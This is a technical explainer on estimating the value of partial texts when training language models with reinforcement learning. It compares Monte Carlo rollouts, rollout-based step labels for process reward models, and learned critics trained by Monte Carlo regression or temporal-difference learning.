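# Monte Carlo and learned value estimates for language models, and what replaces a ground-truth reward

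## Text generation as a sequence of decisions

A large language model writes by choosing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives a probability to every token that could come next, draws one, and appends it to the text. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with long sequences of decisions leading to a score. Developers use it to fit language models to human preferences and to train them on mathematics and code. This report is about the value of an unfinished text, which is the score the text will get on average once the model finishes it. One way to estimate this value is to have the model finish the text many times and average the scores, which gives a Monte Carlo estimate. The other is to train a second model, called a critic, to predict that average directly. Both methods need someone to supply scores for finished texts, but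 most kinds of writing have no true score.

### The decision process

The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process. The process is in some state, an action follows, a transition rule produces the next state, and a reward function pays out a number. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, match each of these parts to text generation, and the match is unusually simple. The state is the prefix, that is, the prompt $x$ plus the tokens written so far:

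$$s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The action is the next token $y_t$, chosen from a vocabulary, which has about 128,000 entries in Meta's Llama 3. The transition only appends that token. The reward is usually zero at every step until the model emits the special token that ends the text or reaches a length limit. The whole text $y$ then gets a single score $R(x,y)$. The policy, written $\pi(y_t \mid s_t)$, is the rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state. Here the policy is the language model, and the probability of a complete text is the product of its token probabilities.

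In text generation, the prefix and the next token fully determine the next state, so all the randomness comes from the policy's sampling. A stored prefix is therefore enough to return to a state and sample as many continuations from it as the budget allows. In most decision processes, the next state also depends on things outside the agent's control. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) introduces this general case with a thermostat that switches a heater on or off, after which the temperature also depends on the physics of the room.

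This simple description applies when a model only writes text, but not when it uses tools. An agent that browses the web or runs code gets replies from an environment, and those replies can be random and can depend on things the text does not show. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) therefore treats agents as a separate and harder problem.

A coarser option is to treat the entire answer as one action with one score. Lambert notes that many training programs work this way. This is fine for some purposes, but a half-written answer is then not a state and has no value to estimate. An intermediate option is to treat each step (a sentence, or a line of a proof) as an action. The definitions below apply to steps without change.

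### Return, value and advantage

A rollout is one completion of a prefix, sampled from the policy to the end of the text. Its return is the total reward from that prefix onward:

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T = R(x,y)$$

The second equality holds because every reward but the last is zero. (Some training schemes also charge a small penalty at each token for drifting away from the original model, and the sum then has more than one term.)

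Textbook definitions multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor between 0 and 1. For text, the factor is almost always 1. Texts end, so the sum of rewards stays finite without discounting. Yang and colleagues also observe that with a single reward at the end, a smaller factor would amount to a preference for short texts. At a factor of 0.999, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens has a discounted return of about 0.37 at its first token, and a correct answer of 10,000 tokens has a return of about 0.00005.

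Three expectations do most of the work from here on:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R(x,y) \mid s]$$

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R(x,y) \mid s, a]$$

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

The value $V$ of a prefix is the expected return if the policy continues writing from it. The action value $Q$ is the expected return if the next token is fixed and the policy continues from there. The advantage $A = Q - V$ is how much better that token is than the policy's average continuation from the same prefix. When the score is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the value is the probability of a pass, as Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*.

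Since a transition only appends a token, the action value of a token is just the value of the prefix one token longer. An advantage is therefore a change in value:

$$A^\pi(s_t, y_t) = V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)$$

with the actual score standing in for $V^\pi(s_{t+1})$ at the last token. If one adds the advantages over a whole text, everything in the middle cancels and the sum is $R(x,y) - V^\pi(x)$. So the advantages share out, token by token, the gap between the score the text received and the score one would have predicted from the prompt.

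An example with two branches makes this concrete. From prompt $x$ the model writes step A with probability 0.4 or step B with probability 0.6. Texts that begin with A end up acceptable 90% of the time, texts that begin with B 20% of the time. An acceptable text scores 1 and any other text 0. Then

$$V(x) = 0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.48$$

The advantage of A is 0.9 − 0.48 = +0.42, and that of B is 0.2 − 0.48 = −0.28. Advantages at a given prefix always sum to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities (here, 0.168 − 0.168 = 0).

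Suppose a text goes through A but still fails, so its score is 0. Step A still gets +0.42, and the tokens after A get a total of −0.90, which attributes the failure to them. The sum is −0.48, which is the score minus $V(x)$.

All of these numbers depend on the policy. If training raises the probability of A to 0.8, the value of the prompt rises to 0.76 and the advantage of A falls to +0.14, even though texts from A are no better or worse than before.

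A single rollout from $x$ returns 0 or 1, so it can never equal the true value, $V(x) = 0.48$. An estimate's error can come from bias or variance. Bias is the difference between the estimate's average over many repetitions and the true quantity. Variance is the average squared distance of individual estimates from their own average. One rollout is an unbiased but very noisy estimate of $V(x)$, with a variance of about 0.25. An estimator that always returns 0.5 has zero variance and a bias of 0.02. It would be far more accurate on this prompt, but badly wrong on a prompt that the model nearly always fails.

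### What the value of an unfinished text is for

The first use is in training, where the problem is called credit assignment. One score at the end carries little information about which earlier choices mattered. According to Zhang, answers to school-level mathematics problems take around 500 tokens and answers to hard competition problems take 10,000 to more than 30,000. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on a 2025 competition set. Several common training methods give every one of those tokens the same credit. This is crude, though by Zhang's account it works for shorter texts. It becomes less and less informative for agents, where one wrong tool call in the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of sound actions after it. Manvi and colleagues illustrate the opposite error with a solution in which the model makes a mistake, notices it, and reaches the right answer.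 Uniform credit rewards the mistake as much as the correction. Estimating a value for each prefix separates the two, because the value drops at the mistake and rises at the correction.

Values also help while a trained model is generating text. In the example, a system that knows the two action values can always take A, which raises the share of acceptable texts from 48% to 90% without changing the model's parameters. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes a method of this type called OVM, which trains a value model to estimate the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. A beam search, which keeps several partial texts at once, then retains the most promising ones. Checking every candidate token would make generation slow. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) instead applies its value model to blocks of text,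 although that model can evaluate a prefix at any token.

A third use is to grade the steps of a solution. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a step as the probability that the final answer will be correct given the problem and the steps so far, which is the value of the prefix. This definition also credits a step for everything that came before it. Suppose that after step A the model writes an empty sentence such as "Let us continue". The value is still 0.9, so the sentence gets a grade of 0.9 even though its advantage is zero. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes how Setlur and colleagues address this by combining the value-style grade with a "process advantage", the improvement over the previous step as measured with a second policy.

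### The policy gradient and its baseline

Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to raise the average score $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]$ over prompts and texts. Nobody can list all possible texts, so the gradient of $J$ has to come from samples. What makes this possible is a small identity: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Applied to the probability of a whole text, it turns the gradient of $J$ into an average over texts the model itself writes. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so each token gets its own term:

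$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The factor $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes token $y_t$ more likely after $s_t$, and the score sets how far to move along it. In this form every token in a text has the same weight. The version with an advantage has the same expectation:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A^{\pi_\theta}(s_t, y_t)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

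To get from one to the other, replace the score by its expectation given the prefix and the token, which is $Q$, and then subtract $V(s_t)$. The replacement cannot alter the average. The subtraction looks as if it should, and the reason it does not is general. Let $b(s)$ be a baseline, any number that depends on the prefix but not on the token drawn next. Its contribution to the expected gradient is

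$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one for any parameter values, so their gradients sum to zero, and multiplying that sum by a constant still gives zero.

What the baseline does change is the noise. Let a single parameter set the log-odds of A against B. The gradient of the log-probability is then +0.6 when the model writes A and −0.4 when it writes B. For one sampled text, the gradient signal at this choice has the following average and variance:

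| Weight on the gradient | Average | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score of the text | 0.168 | 0.121 |
| Score minus $V(x)$ | 0.168 | 0.033 |
| Exact advantage of the step | 0.168 | 0.005 |

Subtracting the value removes nearly three quarters of the variance. Using the exact advantage removes most of the rest, because the weight no longer depends on which later tokens happen to be sampled. Lambert describes the advantage as the weight with the lowest possible variance in theory. This is slightly too strong, since in this example a baseline of 0.62 instead of 0.48, with exact action values, would reduce the variance to zero. But 0.62 depends on the gradients as well as the scores, and the value is the usual choice because it is close enough and has other uses.

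The condition on $b$ is easy to break by accident. Manvi and colleagues consider a critic that receives the finished text and its score while evaluating a prefix of that text. Such a critic can learn to output the score, which makes the difference between score and baseline zero at every token and leaves no training signal. Their own critic receives other texts written for the same prompt and their scores, which is legitimate because those texts are independent of the token in question.

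The guarantee can also fail for an engineering reason. Large training systems use one program to write texts and another to compute gradients, and the two can give slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. The usual remedy is to weight each sample by the ratio of the two probabilities. With the full ratio, a baseline still leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but practitioners often clip extreme ratios to keep training stable. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that adding a constant to every score then changes the expected gradient. The cancellation above relied on the probabilities adding up to one, and it fails when the weights are clipped.

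### What every estimate needs

Any value estimate requires a policy to sample from, prefixes to evaluate, and a score for finished texts. The value is specific to the policy sampled, so estimates go out of date as that policy trains, just as the 0.48 above did. An answer of 23,000 tokens has about 23,000 prefixes, so someone has to choose whether to evaluate all of them or only those that end a step. A short program can supply the score for a sum with a known answer, but no program can supply one for a letter of condolence.

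## Estimating a value by finishing the text many times

A model can always finish a text it has started, so the most direct way to estimate the value of a prefix is to have the model finish it again and again. The procedure has four steps:

1. Feed the prefix $s$ back to the model, as though the model had just written it.
2. Sample $K$ completions, each running to the end of the text and independent of the others.
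3. Score each finished text.
4. Average the scores.

$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(x, y^{(k)})$$

This estimate is unbiased for any $K$, even $K=1$, because the value of $s$ is the expected score of a completion that the policy samples from $s$, and each $y^{(k)}$ is such a completion. Extra rollouts only reduce the variance.

Rollouts give an unbiased estimate of the value under the policy that generates them, and that policy includes the sampling settings. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) used rollouts in place of a critic to train small models on mathematics. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6 (lower temperatures make sampling less random) and stopped every text at 1,024 tokens, so a solution that reached the limit before giving its answer counted as a failure. Rollouts at another temperature, with a longer limit or from a stronger model would give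 an unbiased estimate of a different value.

The advantage of a step takes two estimates, one on each side of it:

$$\hat A(s_t, y_t) = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

The rollouts from $s_t$ must all be newly sampled. Reusing the original text's ending as one of them would make $\hat V(s_t)$ an invalid baseline, because that ending includes $y_t$, the token under evaluation.

### Restarting from the middle

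Branching from the middle of a recorded run predates its use on language models. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) trained simulated robots to walk and neural networks to play Atari games, using two ways of collecting data. The "single path" method runs the policy from start to finish and credits each action with the rewards that followed. The "vine" method records some runs, picks a subset of the states they visited, and tries several actions from each, following each action with a short rollout. For the same number of action-value samples, the vine method gives much less noisy comparisons between actions, but it needs far more calls to the simulator. The better estimates did not always lead to better play. In one run per game, the vine method scored higher than single path on Q*bert (about 7,700 against 2,000) but lower on Seaquest (about 800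 against 1,900).

The vine method also needs a system that can return to any state on request. A physical robot can't return to the middle of a fall, and simulators often can't return to arbitrary states either. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that Gym, a widely used toolkit of reinforcement learning environments, only offers a reset to the starting state. A language model can restart from any point in a text using just the stored prefix. Serving software can also process the prefix once and share the result among all $K$ completions.

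### How many rollouts an estimate takes

With pass/fail scores, each rollout is a coin flip that comes up "pass" with probability $p = V(s)$. The standard error of the average, which is its typical distance from $p$, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

| Rollouts $K$ | Standard error at $p=0.5$ | Standard error at $p=0.9$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
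| 256 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 800 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Kazemnejad and colleagues used 9 rollouts per prefix during training and 256 to get a reference value for checking other estimates. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts.

Comparing two prefixes is harder than evaluating one, because both estimates are noisy and their variances add. Suppose the two values are close to $p$ and differ by $d$. For that difference to equal two standard errors, each prefix needs

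$$K \approx \frac{8\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

rollouts. At $p = 0.5$ and $d = 0.05$ this comes to 800 each. With only nine each, the worse prefix would come out ahead about a third of the time, and the two would tie in nearly a fifth of cases. Large differences are cheap by comparison. In the earlier example, where texts through step A pass 90% of the time and texts through step B 20%, a handful of rollouts is enough.

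The differences are usually small. On competition mathematics, Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps barely change the chance of success. With nine rollouts from each side of a step and $p$ near 0.5, the standard error of the estimated advantage is 0.24, so the estimate for any one step is mostly noise. Training can still work because the gradient averages over thousands of steps and unbiased errors tend to cancel, but this averaging doesn't show whether a particular sentence helped or hurt.

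Errors at neighbouring steps are also linked. Suppose three successive prefixes all have a true value of 0.5, and nine rollouts from each give 4, 6 and 4 passes. The first step then gets an advantage of +0.22 and the second −0.22, although neither step changed the true value. One lucky batch of rollouts can therefore produce a rise followed immediately by an equal fall.

The standard error formula understates the uncertainty when no rollout passes. If all eight rollouts fail, it gives a standard error of zero, but a prefix with a value of 0.1 produces this result 43% of the time, and one with a value of 0.3 does so about 6% of the time.

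### What the rollouts cost

Kazemnejad and colleagues used 512 responses in one training update. If each response has ten steps and each step gets nine rollouts, the update needs $512 \times 10 \times 9 = 46{,}080$ extra completions. Completions that start later in the text are shorter, so $K$ rollouts from each of $n$ evenly spaced prefixes add $K(n+1)/2$ times the length of the original response. In this example, that is about 50 times the original length.

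The table shows this calculation for 500-token answers, which are typical of school mathematics, and for 23,000-token answers, the average length for DeepSeek-R1 on hard competition problems. All the calculations use 512 responses and nine rollouts per prefix.

| Answer length | Prefixes evaluated | Extra completions | Extra tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 10 | 46,080 | 13 million |
| 500 | every token | 2.3 million | 580 million |
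| 23,000 | 10 | 46,080 | 580 million |
| 23,000 | every 50 tokens | 2.1 million | 24 billion |
| 23,000 | every token | 106 million | 1.2 trillion |

With a fixed number of prefixes, the compute needed grows in proportion to the length of the answer. With a fixed spacing between prefixes, it grows with the square of the length, because there are more starting points and each completion is longer. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the top speed of one Nvidia A100 processor at 5,000 tokens per second for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, a single update takes one processor about 42 minutes in the first row and nearly eight years in the last. Newer hardware and larger clusters shorten both times but don't change the ratio between them.

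Agent tasks involve extra work that token counts leave out. When a model has edited files or filled in web forms, restarting from the tenth action means restoring the files, database and web session to their state at that moment for every rollout, then waiting for each later tool call. If the environment can't save and restore its state, the vine method's old restriction applies again. The arithmetic also assumes that a checker can score completions with almost no time or expense; a person who needed one minute for each would take 768 hours to score all 46,080.

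The easiest way to reduce computation is to evaluate fewer prefixes. Kazemnejad and colleagues evaluated only the prefixes that end at a boundary between steps and gave every token within a step the same advantage.

### Using rollouts to label the steps of a solution

Rollouts can also produce training data for a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution and needs many labelled steps to learn from. People produced the early labels, including those in PRM800K, a public dataset of solutions to competition mathematics, but labelling by hand is slow and expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with rollouts. It defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, had a second model complete the solution eight times from each step, and compared the final answers with the known one. A step can then be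 given a soft label, which is the fraction of completions that reach the correct answer (the Monte Carlo estimate), or a hard label, which is 1 if any completion reaches it and 0 otherwise.

The resulting labels were useful for choosing among solutions. A DeepSeek model with 67 billion parameters wrote 256 solutions to each problem in a 500-problem test set. The solution that the process reward model scored highest was correct 47.0% of the time, compared with 45.4% for the most common answer and 45.3% for the solution scored highest by a model trained only on whether final answers were correct.

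Wang and colleagues also labelled 160 steps by hand, from solutions to grade-school word problems, and compared. With four completions per step, the hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time. With more completions the agreement fell, which looks odd until one writes down the probability that a step with value $p$ gets a hard label of 1:

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

If the model recovers from a wrong step one time in ten, the chance that at least one of $K$ completions succeeds is 34% at $K=4$, 57% at $K=8$ and 99.9% at $K=64$. As $K$ grows, the soft label therefore approaches the step's value, while the hard label approaches an indicator of whether success is possible at all. The soft labels moved closer to the human labels as the number of completions grew.

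Labelling every step this way takes a lot of computation, as described above. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces it with a method called OmegaPRM. A process reward model only needs labels up to the first mistake, so OmegaPRM searches for that mistake. It takes a solution with a wrong final answer and runs $K$ rollouts from the midpoint. If any of them succeeds, the first half counts as sound and the search moves to the second half. If none does, the mistake is probably in the first half, so the search continues there. Repeating this on ever smaller pieces takes about $K \log_2 M$ rollouts for a solution of $M$ pieces, while checking every piece takes $KM$. With the 16 pieces and eight rollouts per check that Luo and colleagues used, that is 32 rollouts instead of 128.

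OmegaPRM also stores the rollouts in a tree and searches them for mistakes one at a time. It prioritizes failed rollouts from prefixes that usually succeed, since these contain mistakes the model should have avoided. With the same computing budget, Luo and colleagues got 15 million labelled steps, compared with 200,000 from labelling every step, a 75-fold gain. The binary search explains only about a factor of four at this solution length, so most of the gain presumably comes from reusing rollouts.

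The step labels raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini Pro on the 500-problem set by about two points. An unweighted vote among 64 answers reached 67.2%, and weighting the vote by the process reward model raised this to 69.4%. The paper's headline improvement, from 51% to 69.4%, is larger because the 51% is for a single answer. PRM800K's human labels gave 67.6% in the same comparison. *MM-PRM* (2025) later applied the approach to mathematics problems with images, and describes tree search as the most effective way to produce step labels at scale.

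### A step that can succeed and a step that is correct

The binary search assumes that a model never gets from a wrong step to the right answer, but models often do. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) of Alibaba's Qwen team argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that a rollout average measures how likely a particular model is to succeed from a step, rather than whether the step is correct. A strong model can succeed after a wrong step by noticing and fixing the mistake, and a weak model can fail after a correct step because the rest of the problem is too hard.

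More rollouts do not help distinguish a correct step from a wrong one when both have the same value. For example, a correct step in a very hard problem and a wrong but repairable step in an easier one might both have a value of 0.1. Their rollouts would then have the same distribution of passes and fails, no matter how many were run.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on step labels from four sources. They labeled 860,000 examples using eight rollouts per step, and had a larger language model judge the steps of the same examples. They also used the public *Math-Shepherd* data and the human labels of PRM800K. They tested each trained model on two tasks. In best-of-8 selection, the model picks one of eight solutions, and its score is how often the chosen answer is right, averaged over seven benchmarks. In ProcessBench, the model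 looks for the first mistake, if there is one, in each of 3,400 solutions that people have already marked. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy at locating the mistake in flawed solutions and its accuracy at accepting sound ones.

| Source of step labels | Examples | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | F1 at finding errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollouts (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
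| Rollouts (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The Qwen team's rollout labels came first at selection but did worse than both the judge and the humans at finding errors, despite having more than three times as much data as the humans. Their lead over the human labels at selection was only one percentage point, and taking the most common of the eight answers beat all four models, at 66.2%. The gap in finding errors was much larger and depended on difficulty. The rollout labels beat the human ones on grade-school problems, 74.0 to 68.2, but lost 19.8 to 44.3 on Omni-MATH's olympiad-level problems, where the model trained on them rejected nearly half of the sound solutions. This would be expected if rollouts from correct steps often fail on hard problems.

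The opposite rankings make sense given what each task rewards. Choosing among finished solutions only requires predicting whether the final answer is right, which is what a rollout average estimates. A solution with a right answer and faulty reasoning counts as a success. When Zhang and colleagues tested ProcessBench solutions of this kind, the model trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data found the faulty step in 3.8% of them on average, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on human labels.

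Multiplying step scores to get one score for a solution is reasonable if each score is the probability that one step is correct. It makes little sense if the scores are values, because each value already accounts for the steps still to come. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on rollout labels selected solutions better when they used only the last step's score, while the product or the minimum worked better for models trained on judge or human labels.

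Rollouts remain a valid way to estimate values for training. The policy gradient depends on how well the current policy is expected to do from a prefix, which includes the chance that it repairs its own mistake. The value is misleading when someone treats it as a measure of whether the reasoning is correct.

### Cleaning up rollout labels

Later work tried to remove some of the errors in rollout labels while keeping them inexpensive. Zhang and colleagues kept an example only if the rollouts and the judging model agreed on where the first mistake was. This discarded about 60% of the 860,000 examples, but a model trained on the remaining 40% found errors about as well as one trained on the full set of judge labels. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a larger dataset, filtered the same way, reached an F1 of 73.5. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) object in *SCAN* that such filtering mostly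 copies the large judge's ability into a smaller model. That is probably part of the explanation, but the judge scored only 61.2 on the same test, so the rollouts seem to have contributed something too.

Ding and colleagues compared rollout labels with human labels instead of using a judge. They sorted the errors by how often the labelling model could solve the problem from scratch, which is the value of the prompt. Labels that placed the mistake too early were concentrated on problems the model rarely solved. With the stronger of the models they examined, labels that placed it too late were concentrated on problems the model usually solved, where it could recover from an early slip. To correct for this, they divide each step's rollout average by the value of the prompt and cap the result at 1. In the running example the prompt has a value of 0.48, so step A gets a label of 1 and step B gets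 0.2/0.48, or about 0.42. This keeps a correct step from getting a low label merely because the problem is hard. They apply these soft labels only to the apparent mistake and the two steps before it, because rollouts usually locate the mistake approximately but not exactly.

They also saved computation by running step-by-step rollouts only on solutions with wrong answers. Eight rollouts for each of ten steps is 80 completions per solution, and solutions with right answers to problems the model usually solves contain few mistakes anyway. With 197,000 examples, their model reached an F1 of 59.1, against 56.5 for PRM800K's human labels. The advantage comes from the easier problems. On the OlympiadBench part of the test, the human labels were still ahead, 50.7 to 45.9. (The paper also reports an improvement from 19.9 to 59.1, but the 19.9 belongs to the untrained model acting as a judge, so it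 says little about ordinary rollout labels.)

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found much lower label accuracy than the 86% in *Math-Shepherd*. On human-labelled steps from PRM800K, hard labels from eight rollouts were right between 61% and 67% of the time, depending on the model. The PRM800K problems are harder than the grade-school problems used for the 86% figure, which was also based on only 160 steps. More capable models did not always produce better labels. Labels from a 32-billion-parameter model were right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model.

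In one of their examples, the task is to find the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. The solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. A process reward model trained on plain rollout labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100. In another example, the same model gave 40.3 to a correct conversion of a base-3 number.

Xie and colleagues corrected the two kinds of error separately. For wrong steps that look right, they had a language model read each successful rollout and count it as a failure for the step if it explicitly retracted that step. This raised the F1 of the trained model from 30.4 to 44.3. Correct steps that look wrong are harder to catch, because a later failure contains no evidence about the earlier step. For these, they trained a model, replaced labels with the model's scores where the two strongly disagreed, and trained again, for three rounds. The F1 rose to 57.4,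 and the false claim about 481 ended up with a score of 35.8. Using a model's scores to replace its training labels is risky if most of the labels are wrong, so the first correction has to remove enough errors for the disagreements to be informative.

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) treats the passes behind a hard label as draws from a binomial distribution and shows that steps labelled correct on only a few passes are the least reliable. Zhang and colleagues tried every threshold for calling a step correct, from one pass in eight to seven, and both selection and error finding got worse as the threshold rose. A stricter threshold removes some lucky recoveries, but it also causes correct steps in hard problems to be labelled wrong, and these were apparently more common.

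All of these methods need a known answer to compare each rollout with. Luo and colleagues list this as a limitation of their approach and say that open-ended tasks would require a different one.

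## Training a model to predict the value

Estimating values with rollouts takes a new batch for every prefix. A critic avoids this repeated sampling by learning from finished, scored texts to predict the value of prefixes it has never seen. Training a policy already produces scored texts, so the critic needs no extra training data.

### One pass for all the prefixes

A critic usually starts as a copy of the language model. At each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which summarizes the text so far. An output layer turns the hidden state into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. In a critic, the output layer produces a single number instead:

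$$\hat V_\phi(s_t) = w^\top h_t + b$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state at the last token of the prefix $s_t$, and $w$ and $b$ are learned along with the rest of the critic's parameters, $\phi$.

The hidden state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so running the critic once over a finished text gives a prediction for every prefix without using later tokens. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, contrast the critic with a standard reward model, which has much the same architecture but applies its output layer only to the final token.

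Training a critic takes far less computation than running rollouts. For 512 responses of 500 tokens each, nine rollouts from every token came to about 580 million generated tokens. A critic processes the same responses in one pass of 256,000 tokens. Updating its parameters takes about three times as much computation as that pass, so the total is equivalent to processing about a million tokens. The critic can also process all the tokens of a text in parallel, while a rollout has to generate them one after another.

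We don't know how wrong a given prediction from a critic is. Unlike an average of rollouts, a critic can be wrong in the same direction every time, and running it again gives the same number.

### Two kinds of training target

Training a critic means adjusting $\phi$ to reduce the squared difference between its prediction for each prefix and some target. The simplest target is the return the text received. This is Monte Carlo regression, and it works because the mean of a set of scores is the number with the smallest average squared distance from them. If four texts share a prefix, and three score 1 and one scores 0, the best single prediction for that prefix is 0.75.

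Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, proved this for partial solutions to mathematics problems. They sampled many solutions to each problem, labeled every prefix of a solution 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and trained a model to minimize the squared error. The best fit assigns each prefix the average outcome of the sampled solutions that begin with it. Their model needs no rollouts when it guides a search. On the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four given numbers to make 24, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 11% of puzzles when it always wrote its most probable next token. Searching with the value model, with 20 candidates at each step, raised this to 78.7%. Taking the most common answer among 100 solutions solved 11.7%.

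These labels are very noisy for any single text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *TPPO* that every prefix of a response gets the same observed target when the only reward comes at the end. In the earlier example, 90% of texts that go through step A pass, but one that fails still gives the prefix ending in A a target of 0. The targets are right on average, but the critic needs many texts to learn that average.

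The alternative is temporal-difference learning. Its target is the next reward plus the critic's own prediction for the next prefix:

$$r_t + \hat V_\phi(s_{t+1})$$

Bootstrapping means using a prediction as part of the target for another prediction. For text, the reward is zero until the end, so the target for every prefix except the last is the prediction one token later. The target for the last prefix is the final score.

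Suppose a text has three tokens, the critic predicts 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6 before the first, second and third, and the finished text scores 1. Monte Carlo regression moves all three predictions toward 1. Temporal-difference learning moves the first prediction toward 0.7, the second toward 0.6 and only the third toward 1.

Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program used temporal-difference learning before it had that name. The program compared its evaluations of successive positions and used the difference to correct the earlier evaluation. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gave the general method, proved that it converges in special cases, and argued that it makes better use of limited experience than training on final outcomes.

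An example in the standard textbook, by Sutton and Barto (2018), *Reinforcement Learning*, shows how the two targets can lead to different answers from the same data. Someone observes eight runs of an unknown process with two states, A and B:

- One run starts in A, moves to B with a reward of 0, and ends with a reward of 0.
- Six runs start in B and end with a reward of 1.
- One run starts in B and ends with a reward of 0.

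Both methods give B a value of 3/4, because six of the eight visits to B ended with a reward of 1. The only run through A returned 0, so Monte Carlo gives $V(A) = 0$, which matches that run exactly. Temporal-difference learning, repeated over the same eight runs until the values settle, instead gives $V(A) = 3/4$, the same value as B, because A led to B with no reward on the way.

The second answer uses seven runs that never visited A. It is the better guess if the process is Markov, meaning that what happens after B doesn't depend on how the process reached B. In general, temporal-difference learning on a fixed set of runs finds the values that would be correct if the observed frequencies were the true probabilities.

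### Why text removes the usual advantage

Now suppose that A and B are pieces of text. The state after A is now the prefix AB, which is a different state from B at the start of a text. Only one text passes through AB, and it scored 0. Temporal-difference learning therefore gives AB a value of 0, and then A a value of 0, as Monte Carlo does.

Temporal-difference learning and Monte Carlo give the same values for any set of texts if the critic is a table with a separate entry for each prefix. A prefix contains its whole history, so there is only one way to reach it. At the end of each text, both methods use the observed score. One token earlier, temporal-difference learning averages the values of the observed next prefixes, weighted by how many texts went to each, which equals the average score of all texts that pass through the current prefix. The same argument applies at each earlier token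 back to the prompt, so temporal-difference learning gives the Monte Carlo average at every prefix.

Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, worked out when the two methods differ and by how much. They consider a table of values for a Markov process with finitely many states. As the number of observed runs grows, the mean squared error of temporal-difference learning at a state $s$, divided by that of Monte Carlo, approaches

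$$C(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \mu_s}\!\left[\frac{\text{expected visits to } s' \text{ that come after } s}{\text{expected visits to } s'}\right]$$

The average is over states $s'$ that can follow $s$, and the weights $\mu_s$ are larger for states that runs from $s$ visit often and where the next transition adds a lot of noise. Temporal-difference learning gains a lot when most visits to those later states come from runs that don't pass through $s$, which makes $C(s)$ small, and gains nothing when all of them come through $s$, which makes $C(s) = 1$.

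Their example is a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page, all leading to the same checkout page. Few visitors click through and few of those buy, so the sales from any one version give a poor estimate of its value. Temporal-difference learning estimates the chance of a sale at checkout from the visitors to all 100 versions, then multiplies it by each version's click rate. The method helps even more with estimating the difference in value between two states, because an error in the value of a state that both lead to cancels out. In a simulated process with five states at each of about 120 stages, temporal-difference learning had about a fifth of Monte Carlo's squared error for single values, and as little as a hundredth for differences.

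Cheikhi and Russo also consider the case where the shop's records treat "checkout after version 7" and "checkout after version 8" as different states. No two versions then share a later state, so the gain disappears. The same happens when the states are prefixes of text, because each prefix includes all the text that came before.

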